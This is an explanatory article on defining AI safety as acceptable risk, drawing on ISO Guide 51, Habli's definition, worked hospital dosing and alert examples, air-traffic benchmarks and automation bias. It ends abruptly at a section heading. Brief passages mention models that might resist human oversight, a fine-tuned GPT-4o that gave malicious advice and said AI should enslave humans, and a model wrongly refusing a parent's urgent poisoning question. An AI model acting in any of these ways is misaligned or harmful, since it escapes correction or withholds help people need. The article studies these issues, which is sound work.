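# AI safety as acceptable risk in human and institutional settings

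## What safety means when no system is free of risk

Safety engineering tries to prevent accidents in aircraft, medical devices, chemical plants and other technology that can hurt people. Because no technology in use is free of risk, safety engineers call a system safe when the risk of harm from using it in a particular setting is low enough to accept. Researchers now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence (AI). By this definition, a hospital or a car company cannot determine whether its AI is safe by testing the model alone, because the risk also depends on who uses the model, what they do with its output and whether anyone notices when the output is wrong.

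The usual reference for the terms is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, though British regulators distinguish them. It also advises standards writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", on the grounds that the public misreads "safe" as protected from every hazard.

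The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, similarly defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. As Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard treats a risk as unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This technical standard for brakes and steering therefore depends on a moral judgement about which risks are acceptable.

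### From a wrong output to an injured patient

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. ISO 26262 has a narrower definition, which covers only physical injury to people. Other definitions are broader and include damage to rights or to social goods such as fair elections.

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm if other conditions are met. This wording is close to the engineer Nancy Leveson's. She uses the term only for states that the system should never be in, which gives designers specific states to eliminate. Dobbe (2022) applies her work to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

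An invented case shows how the terms relate. A hospital uses a model that reads patients' records and recommends doses of heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting. A nurse enters a patient's weight as 176, meaning pounds. The model treats the figure as kilograms and recommends 2.2 times the correct dose. A doctor approves it, the infusion starts, and the patient bleeds internally.

The harm is the bleeding, and the hazard is the excessive dose in the record awaiting approval. The dose has hurt nobody yet, and several safeguards could still prevent the bleeding. The software could reject a weight far from the one recorded at the patient's last visit. The doctor or a pharmacist could recalculate the dose. The pump could block any rate above a set maximum. A blood test a few hours later could show that the patient's blood is clotting too slowly, in time for staff to give a drug that reverses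 heparin.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks such measures. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, here perhaps with scales that send the weight to the record in kilograms. They should then add guards, such as the pump's limit, and turn last to information for users, such as a notice telling nurses which unit to enter. The guide uses this order because experience shows that well-designed guards can fail, that people get around them, and that users may not follow instructions.

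Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In the Guide, that probability depends on exposure to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is a dangerous overdose, that a pharmacist stops nine in ten of these, and that blood tests let staff reverse half of the rest before any injury. The probability that a recommendation causes injury is then 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 20,000. A small clinic that buys the same model but has no pharmacist on duty, and tests too rarely to catch the overdoses, faces a probability of one in 1,000, which is twenty times higher.

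The multiplication holds only if each rate describes the cases that reach that check. A pharmacist who has come to trust the software will stop fewer than nine in ten errors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from past disasters for people who build AI (AUC is a common score of model performance). It argues that organisations multiply small failure probabilities for single components in this way and then ignore the tiny result, although many accidents come from the way components interact.

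Multiplying probability by severity can also hide a difference that people care about. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of one death and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year. An older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick, which *The Missing Variable* (2025) uses for AI, keeps the parts separate. It writes risk as a set of triplets,

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n,

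where sᵢ is an accident scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its possible harms with their own probabilities. The list keeps the rare catastrophe visible.

Business managers use "risk" more loosely. In ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, it means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be positive. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) borrow the structure of ISO 31000 for the most capable general-purpose models but give Guide 51 priority on content, because Guide 51 is about harm to people.

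### Habli's definition for AI

Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, has applied the engineering definition of safety to AI. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". An earlier edition of Guide 51 (ISO/IEC, 1990) already had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and Habli added "caused by the use of AI". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead defines safety as a property of the AI system itself, which must do no unintended harm even when the conditions of its deployment are uncertain. Under that definition, a developer could hope to establish that a model is safe before anyone has decided where it will be used, whereas Habli's definition requires someone to name a use before safety can be assessed.

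Habli examines each element of the definition, starting with AI itself. The safety of AI is hard to assess because the specification that developers work from often captures only part of what people want the system to do, and because engineers struggle to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. The next element is context, which includes other software, physical devices such as scanners, the surrounding environment, the people who read the system's output, and a political setting in which, for example, managers may rely on AI because they are short of staff. Context also affects the model itself, which carries the biases of its training data.

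Software can cause harm directly, as when it steers a car, or indirectly, as when it advises a clinician who makes the final decision. The cause can also lie much earlier, as in Habli's example of a model that gives unsafe advice on medicines because its training data included promotional marketing. Because large models are opaque, such causes are hard to trace, both for engineers trying to prevent the harm and for anyone trying to hold someone responsible afterwards.

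Habli's account of harm starts with physical and psychological injury. It leaves open whether discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy belong under "safety" or under a broader heading such as responsible AI, but assessors should consider them either way. Intent distinguishes accidents from malicious harms, which are a security matter. Surgery complicates this distinction because a surgeon cuts the patient on purpose and with good reason.

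Risk is the element that general-purpose models complicate most. For a system with a single job, engineers can name hazards, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and try to estimate how often each leads to harm. Developers of general-purpose models often avoid stating a purpose. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, knows the purpose but usually lacks sufficient access to the model and its training data, so neither party has all the information needed for a good estimate.

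The two remaining elements are acceptability and confidence. Habli regards "acceptable to whom?" and "given what else?" as social questions that affected people or their representatives should help to answer. Confidence is included because nobody can be certain that a risk is acceptable. For instance, a diagnostic model may do badly on rare diseases, partly because doctors know little about them. Engineers can set out how sure they are, and why, in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

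### Measuring risk, judging safety

Habli's distinction between the size of a risk and its acceptability goes back to the 1970s. *Of Acceptable Risk* (Lowrance, 1976), a study under the auspices of the US National Academy of Sciences, has separate chapters on "Measuring risk" and "Judging safety". Measuring risk is the empirical work of estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Judging safety is a decision about values. Mitcham's *Risk and Safety* quotes Lowrance's definition: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable".

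Harold Davis concluded in *Public safety*, a September 1976 Physics Today editorial about the book, that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety. In his view, they can only measure or estimate risk, and the public or its representatives must then decide whether to accept it.

Two people can therefore agree on a system's risk but disagree about whether it is safe. The hospital's figure is one injury in 20,000 recommendations. A manager who knows that doctors working by hand injure more patients than that may call the system safe. A patient who could take a different drug with less danger of bleeding may not. Both have the right figure, so a more precise count of injuries would not settle their disagreement. At the clinic, the risk itself is higher, so a regulator could apply one standard to both sites and find the same model safe in the hospital but unsafe in the clinic.

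Robotaxis in San Francisco have caused a dispute of this kind. Koopman and Widen describe cars that stop in the road when they meet a situation they cannot handle. Stopping lowers the chance of a crash but can also hold up a fire engine. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, none definitively shown to have harmed a person. Someone who looks only at crashes and someone who looks at delayed emergency crews could accept all these facts and still disagree, partly because they count different harms.

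The two activities Lowrance distinguishes overlap in practice. For *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists in the United States about cancer risks at work. Among those employed by industry, 80 per cent believed that carcinogens have a threshold dose below which they do no damage, compared with 37 per cent of government scientists. A National Academy of Sciences committee had found no conclusive biological evidence either way.

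The respondents also disagreed about animal tests. Among government scientists, 69 per cent agreed that a substance that conclusively causes tumours in animals should count as a human carcinogen, compared with 27 per cent of scientists in industry. The interviews cannot show whether employers shaped these beliefs or people chose employers who shared them, but they do show that values can enter a risk estimate before anyone asks whether the risk is acceptable. This can happen wherever the evidence runs out and an expert has to make an assumption. The same committee counted close to fifty such points in a risk assessment. Lowrance's distinction still helps to separate the part of a disagreement that more data could settle from the part that it could not, but an expert's estimate of risk also involves judgement.

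Other critics object to the definition itself. According to Mitcham, the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger wanted it to specify that people must judge the risk with adequate knowledge. Some philosophers point out that acceptability depends on benefits in a way that safety does not. A person escaping from slavery may reasonably accept a high risk of death, but nobody would call the escape safe. This objection is right about ordinary language, and it is a good reason to state the size of a risk alongside any judgment that it is acceptable. The political theorist Langdon Winner feared that safety campaigns' earlier goal of eliminating particular dangers would give way to endless "studying, weighing, comparing".

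Kroll and colleagues make a similar criticism of today's AI industry. In their view, safety means eliminating defined losses in every system state that analysts foresee. They warn against confusing this with risk management, which trades losses against costs and settles on limits such as "as low as reasonably practicable". They think talk of acceptable risk can lend respectability to decisions that a company really made for financial reasons.

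The danger is real, but their alternative still requires a value judgement, now about which outcomes to rule out rather than how much risk to accept. They want democratic discussion of which losses to count, and they grant that nobody can claim absolute safety, only safety relative to a model of the system and its assumptions. They agree with Habli that a claim of safety means nothing without a context of use.

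### The system includes the people

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it acts. For AI, Dobbe lists three components: technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. In the heparin case, these are the dosing model, the staff who handle its recommendations, and arrangements such as the night rota or a rule that two people must sign for a high dose. Dobbe treats safety as an emergent property, which means it arises from the combination of these parts and an inspector could not find it by examining them separately.

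Engineers learned this from the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles, which the United States was developing in the 1950s. Each designer answered for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and many problems where the parts met went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of becoming operational, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). The air force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, but it could not do so here because the missiles had no pilots. In system safety, the approach that grew out of such failures, engineers analyse the whole system. By 1962 its practitioners in the aerospace programmes had founded the International System Safety Society in California. Leveson later extended the analysis upwards to managers and regulators, as parts of what practitioners call a control structure.

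### Three kinds of threshold

Anyone who accepts some risk needs a limit on how much. Discussions of AI safety mention many thresholds, but people often confuse three meanings of the word "threshold".

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. The hospital might decide to tolerate no more than one serious bleed per 50,000 recommendations, which would make its present rate of one in 20,000 too high. Such a limit is one form of risk acceptance criterion, which is any rule for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

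A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers safeguards. The idea applies mainly to the most capable general-purpose models. For example, a developer might commit to restricting access once a model can give a novice effective help towards making a biological weapon. The ability is a proxy for a risk that is hard to estimate directly, but it doesn't account for how many people would try to misuse the model, what else they would need, or who might stop them.

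A decision threshold is the model score at which a deployed system acts, raises an alert or refers a case to a person. Suppose the hospital also has a model that scores patients from 0 to 1 for signs of bleeding and alerts a nurse at 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 will catch at least as many bleeds and usually raise more false alarms. Whether patients are better off depends on how many alarms the nurses have time to answer.

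These limits can lead to different conclusions about the same system. The dosing model has no dangerous abilities and would never reach a capability threshold, but in a clinic where nobody checks its output, it exceeds the hospital's risk threshold by a factor of fifty. A model well above a capability threshold may add little risk while its developer keeps it behind strict access controls. A vendor's statement that its product acts only on scores above 0.99 describes a software setting, and no one can work out from it how many patients will be hurt.

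## How safety differs from accuracy, reliability, security and alignment

An AI system can be accurate, reliable, secure or aligned with human values and still pose an unacceptable risk of harm. Each of these qualities affects that risk, and companies often cite evidence of them when they call a product safe.

### An accurate model that misses patients

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct. For a model that raises alarms, sensitivity and specificity are more useful to a buyer. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag.

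A hospital might run a warning model on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 will deteriorate. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, the model would raise 180 true alerts, along with 490 false ones from the 9,800 patients who stay stable. Its accuracy would be 94.9 per cent. A model that never raised an alert would be 98 per cent accurate but would miss all 200 patients who deteriorate.

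Nearly three in four of the nurses' alerts are false. Suppose the nurses still act on 95 per cent of the true ones, so that they reach 171 of the 200 patients and miss 29. After months of false alarms they respond less often, a problem clinicians call alarm fatigue, and act on only 60 per cent of the true alerts. They now miss 92 patients, even though the model's scores have not changed.

If the model has sensitivity s and staff act on a share r of its true alerts, the number of patients missed is 200 × (1 − s × r).

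| Sensitivity | True alerts acted on | Patients reached | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 171 | 29 |
| 90% | 60% | 108 | 92 |
| 100% | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 50% | 95% | 95 | 105 |

Even if a model flagged every deteriorating patient, tired staff would fail to respond to 80 of them, almost three times as many as attentive staff would miss with the imperfect model. These figures count patients who got no response, not patients who were injured. A nurse on routine rounds may find some of the missed patients in time, and some patients who did get a response may die anyway. To estimate the harm, the hospital would have to follow up both groups.

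A model can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of treatment as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Because Black patients spend less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of stand-in introduced it.

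The best model may also depend on whether a person reviews the output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dietzsch and Shiguemori, 2026) compares models for detecting suspicious air traffic. Models that combine several kinds of data reached 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for a simpler baseline, but the most accurate model was systematically overconfident. The second most accurate model's outputs showed uncertainty in ambiguous cases, and the researchers judged that kind of model better for systems with human review.

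### When some errors matter more than others

In air traffic control, a standard accuracy score can count a dangerous mistake the same as a minor one. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tested eight language models on 500 real exchanges between controllers and pilots. The models had to extract the action and details such as the callsign (the aircraft's radio name), altitude, runway and any conditions. The standard measure for this task, F1, combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. F1 penalises a wrong altitude no more than a wrong name for the control tower.

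The team asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious each kind of error would be, and turned their ratings into weights. Callsign, altitude and runway have a weight of 1, heading 0.8, radio frequency 0.4 and the name of the control unit 0.2. For each action, the score is

exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ),

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, mᵢ is 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it did not, and ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. One serious miss pulls this score close to zero, however many minor items are right.

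In the team's worked example, a controller tells an aircraft to turn to a heading and contact the tower on a given frequency. The weights of the four items total 2.4. A model that misses only the frequency scores 0.15, while one that misses only the heading scores 0.02. A plain weighted average would give 0.83 and 0.67. The scores depend on the arbitrary choice of ε. With ε set to 0.001 instead, they would be 0.32 and 0.10. The order would stay the same, but the scores are not probabilities that an instruction is safe.

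In one test case, a model correctly read an instruction to climb to flight level 340 but lost the callsign. Its F1 score was 0.889, but its consequence-weighted score was 0.01 because nobody could tell from the output which aircraft should climb. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, reported that models had scored a perfect 1.0 while getting a runway or altitude wrong. A wrong runway counts as an error, so F1 cannot reach 1.0 in that case, but even a score near 0.9 is misleading.

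GPT-5.4, the best model without extra training or examples, averaged 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the weighted score. It got every required item right in 44 per cent of the exchanges. These tests date from April 2026, so newer models may do better. Controllers' ratings of 200 outputs for operational acceptability correlated more strongly with the weighted score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44), which is some evidence that the weighted score measures what matters to them.

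A second test used 1,000 versions of pilots reading instructions back, most with deliberate errors. It showed a difference between GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus that a buyer would miss by looking only at their weighted scores on the first task, which were almost identical at 0.338 and 0.343. GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46 per cent of the readbacks, compared with 5 per cent for Qwen-Plus.

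*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used ground-control recordings from Singapore's Changi Airport to test language models. The leading models usually recognised callsigns, often more than 94 per cent of the time, but several models identified fewer than one runway in five. Runways made up only 68 of the 4,779 labelled items, so this failure would barely lower a simple count of correct items.

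Weighting errors by consequence is an improvement, but the result still measures only the model. In air traffic control, a pilot reads an instruction back and the controller can correct mistakes, so the number of dangerous errors that reach an aircraft also depends on how well the pilot and controller do this. Chang and colleagues say their weights express relative importance, not accident probability, and recommend adding independent cross-checks and human review.

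### What safety benchmarks count

Developers also test models on safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 170 tested only for risks that researchers already knew and had defined, for example with a fixed list of prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful advice. For 166, the main or only result was a pass rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

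Risk depends on how severe a harm is and how likely it is. A pass rate does not measure severity, and it gives a frequency only for prompts that researchers chose, which can differ greatly from the frequency in use. To better estimate likelihood in use, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of benchmark requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxicity. Toxic requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for toxicity.

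This calculation assumes that the model refuses real users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, though real users may phrase their requests differently. It also covers only the model's answers, and as Yu and colleagues point out, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to people. A refusal can even cause harm, for example when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach and the model refuses because it mistakes the question for one about poisoning someone.

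### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Engineers call a component reliable if it performs its specified function under stated conditions for as long as needed. In the heparin example, a reliable infusion pump delivers exactly the rate staff set, even when that rate is an overdose.

According to Kroll and colleagues, when Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. That record showed how the subsystem performed in a different aircraft, with crews who had different information. The MAX version had key differences that Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

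Kroll and colleagues argue more generally from cases like this that interactions between parts can cause an accident even when no part has failed. Benchmark scores, bias measures and robustness tests describe only one part, the model, so good results on them cannot establish that the whole system is safe. Even formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, cannot establish this. The proof holds only under the conditions that the specification's writers assumed, and it does not cover the software's interactions with other components.

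Component scores are not enough by themselves, but they can still be useful in a wider estimate. To work out its 29 missed patients, the hospital needed to know both the model's sensitivity and how often staff acted on alerts.

A system can also be safe with an unreliable component. Suppose that a dosing model fails on one order in five, reports each failure, and leaves a pharmacist to calculate the dose. Patients are no worse off as long as the pharmacist has time. This approach only works where the component can stop without causing harm, unlike an aircraft engine over the ocean. Kroll and colleagues cite research on "high-reliability organizations", which can keep strong safety records with equipment they know to be unreliable because they look for small irregularities and cross-check one another's work.

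### Security, and the claim that AI safety is really security

Many engineers, like Habli, separate safety from security by intent. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates them by the direction of the harm. Safety work stops a system from damaging its surroundings, while security work protects it from a hostile environment. Even if a hospital keeps every intruder out of its records, a nurse who enters a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms can still cause an overdose.

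Security software can cause harm too. In 2024 a badly formatted update to a popular security-scanning program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets, with no attacker involved. Safety and security also overlap, because an intruder who changes a patient's recorded weight creates the same hazard as the nurse's mistake.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, November 2026) argues that what the developers of the most capable models call safety is really security. It criticizes the frameworks these companies publish to set thresholds for their own models, and the laws that build on those frameworks.

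Singhal uses the ISO/IEC Guide 51 definition of safety and defines computer security as the enforcement of a policy that divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Singhal then identifies three differences. Society sets the standard for safety, while the owner of a system writes its security policy. Safety is a property of the whole system, including its users, while people typically enforce security at a boundary, often around one component. Safety work can stop, at least for a time, once the remaining risk is tolerable, but security work against an adversary who adapts has to continue.

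According to Singhal, developers' frameworks match security in each respect. The company writes the thresholds, the safeguards surround the model, and success means the model stays within its limits. Better limits will not produce safety, because no policy can anticipate every situation and each added safeguard can create new ways to fail. Singhal compares this approach to locking a gun in a safe. The gun is secure, but people are safe from guns because of the laws, training and norms that govern those who hold them.

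The contrast over who sets the standard is weaker than Singhal's argument requires. A bus company that decides for itself how many crashes are acceptable has still set a limit on harm, even if passengers can object that the decision was not the company's to make. Singhal notes that Meta commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". That is a safety criterion, and the objection to it is about whether Meta is a legitimate judge of what is acceptable. The contrast over stopping is a matter of degree, as Singhal partly grants, because engineers reassess tolerable risk when conditions change and security teams also accept some remaining risk.

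The frameworks also cover models that might resist human oversight when nobody is attacking them. If safety and security differ by intent, this is a safety problem, because no outside adversary is involved. It is also a safety problem under Khlaaf's distinction, because the harm would come from the system. Calling it a security problem makes sense only if the model itself counts as the adversary.

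The point about scope is much stronger. A developer can follow its framework fully while a hospital or a bank uses the model in a way that endangers people. Singhal accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary and acknowledges that practice is changing, citing OpenAI's November 2026 account of safeguards at every stage from training to deployment. The claim that safeguards on the model are insufficient holds up well and does not depend on relabelling them as security, since Kroll and colleagues reach it without doing so.

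### An aligned model in a harmful use

Alignment research tries to make the goals and behaviour of AI systems match human values. Khlaaf classifies alignment as a system requirement, meaning a statement of what a system should do to meet people's needs. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety analyst then looks for harm the car could cause by meeting that requirement. In Khlaaf's example, this leads to a rule that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

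The difference matters when the people using a model want something harmful, or want something reasonable and get it wrong. Suppose a public office uses an aligned model to write clear, polite letters telling people that their benefits have stopped. Every letter is faithful to the file, but the office has misread the law, and thousands of people lose their rent money. The model has no copy of the law and no way to tell that the files are wrong. Singhal makes a similar point about training models to refuse misuse, noting that a model has only the information it is given and cannot independently establish a deployer's purpose or what happens to its output afterwards.

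Khlaaf argues that systems built to well-intentioned specifications still cause harms that nobody foresaw, so a separate risk assessment is necessary even if we define alignment broadly enough to include never contributing to harm. This is persuasive, but Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, which goes too far for systems that can act without waiting for a person. If such a system has goals that conflict with its users' interests, that is a hazard in the ordinary engineering sense, and an analyst should list it alongside hazards such as a faulty sensor.

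### When the model settles the question

Kroll and colleagues agree that the properties of a model are necessary for responsible design. In some cases they matter more than anything else in the system. In the last row of the hospital table, attentive staff use a model that detects only half of the deteriorating patients, and they miss 105. They would still miss 100 if they acted on every true alert, but only 29 if the model's sensitivity rose to 90 per cent. With tired staff and the better model, attention matters more than sensitivity. Restoring the staff's attention would prevent 63 misses, while perfect sensitivity would prevent 12.

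The model also matters most to safety when nobody has time to correct its errors. If a car's vision system fails to detect a pedestrian a few metres ahead, a passenger cannot make up for the error. The model matters more, too, when thousands of organisations use it, because a flaw can reach all of them at once, which reliability engineers call a common-mode failure. Singhal, who wants attention to move away from the model, gives an example of a flaw that spread well beyond the task being trained. Researchers who trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure computer code produced a model that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics and asserted that AI should enslave humans. A hospital could not easily have predicted this from the model's coding work, and careful staff would have been a poor substitute for fixing the model.

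A model's limits can sometimes rule out a particular harm. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-2, released in 2019, could not help with weapon design in the way GPT-5 could. No user or organisation could have changed that by deploying GPT-2 badly. But GPT-2 could still have caused other harms, so this limit would not have made it safe for a hospital to use.

### Which harms count

These comparisons all assume some agreement about what counts as harm. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of safety has widened in discussions of AI. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words such as "bullying" had come to cover more behaviour. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of cases, such as bullying among adults at work, and vertically when they apply it to milder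 cases.

According to Fearnley and Habli, people who write about AI have extended safety beyond the harms that engineers usually count, horizontally to systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to everyday emotional wellbeing. They include existential risk, even though engineers have always counted deaths, because the worry extends to humanity losing control of its future.

Some people want AI safety to have a wide scope. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote in Science in 2023 that making advanced AI safe means dealing with risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. The same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government to include structural harms, such as the erosion of democratic institutions, and supply-chain harms, such as poor working conditions. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini favour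 a definition that includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Fearnley and Habli cite their point that a field's boundaries affect whom researchers work with, how others evaluate their work and who takes part in policy debates.

Others want to keep the term narrow. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration governments signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking America's workplace safety agency to deal with discrimination and layoffs as well as physical injuries. Other critics think the attention given to existential risk has overshadowed decades of engineering work on robust and reliable systems.

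Laws and policies reflect these differences. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered discrimination, with SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that addressed mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang argues that because "safety" is vague, groups with different concerns can work together, but it can also be unclear whose safety they mean.

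In the hospital example, the model fails to flag 20 of the 200 deteriorating patients. Suppose all 20 belong to an ethnic minority that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients. An engineer with a narrow definition of harm would count any resulting injuries, just as if the misses had been spread evenly. On a wider definition, the unequal burden is itself a harm, and the hospital might have to correct it even if the total number of injuries were acceptable. The narrow definition already covers much of what worries people about bias in this case. But if a public office wrongly refused benefits to the same minority, there might be almost no injuries to count.

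Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good overall, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word stops being useful in practice, and that companies can more easily present general improvements in a model as progress on safety. A definition that is too narrow would leave out real harms. They ask people to state which harms they mean, and this can be done in a safety case. The hospital could set one limit on missed patients and another on the difference in miss rates between groups, so that a good result on the first could not make up for a bad one on the second.

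## How the people using a system change its risk

Organisations often try to make an AI system safer by having a person check its output. The person will miss some errors, but people and machines tend to fail in different ways, so two imperfect checks should be better than one. Radpour (2026) uses this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* to defend AI assistants in scientific laboratories. Another team had tested language models on spotting laboratory hazards and judged them unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70 per cent. Radpour replies that a model with that score could still help a researcher who finds 80 per cent.

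Suppose a researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and a model misses 30 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they would miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3), less than a third of what the researcher would miss alone. Even a tired researcher on a night shift, who misses half of hazards, would miss only 15 per cent with the model's help.

Independence means that the person is no more likely to miss a hazard when the model has missed it. If their misses tend to coincide, the joint rate is higher:

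joint miss = qh·qa + r·√(qh(1−qh)·qa(1−qa)),

where qh is the person's miss rate, qa is the AI's, and r is the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, only the first term remains, and the answer is 6 per cent. When r is 0.5, the second term adds about 9 percentage points.

| How the misses are related | Hazards both miss | Share of the AI's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 6% | 80% |
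| Weakly correlated (r = 0.25) | 11% | 65% |
| Strongly correlated (r = 0.5) | 15% | 49% |
| As correlated as these rates allow (r ≈ 0.76) | 20% | 33% |
| The person simply follows the AI | 30% | 0% |

In the fourth row, the AI misses everything the person misses, so it adds nothing to what the person would find alone. The last row is worse than having no AI, because the person has stopped looking and their own miss rate has risen from 20 to 30 per cent. All five rows assume that the person acts on every hazard the AI finds, which the tired nurses in the earlier hospital example did not do.

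Radpour recognises that uncritical deference to an advisory AI is dangerous but expects the AI's errors to stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. This is plausible for lapses caused by fatigue, since a model does not get tired, but less plausible for problems that are hard for both people and models.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were difficult to diagnose. An AI assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses in some consultations and ran hidden in the others. When the hidden assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 38.8 per cent of the time, so the doctors' and the AI's errors were correlated even when the AI could not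 influence the doctor. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, the figure was 55.8 per cent, but in a study this small the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Researchers first described it in aviation.

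Clinicians made errors of commission, in which they acted on a computer's wrong advice, before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. One in ten led to unnecessary drug treatment.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known experiment, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures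 were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

As Sánchez points out, real screening systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient depended on these readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway even experts, but hospitals cannot use its figures to predict how many cancers they will miss.

Fewer studies have examined omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent when they had the AI. If the AI misses 30 per cent of cancers, as in the laboratory example, this would raise the joint miss rate from about 9 to 18 per cent. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so these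 figures are only a rough guide.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of judging advice when the answer is uncertain.

### The cost of checking

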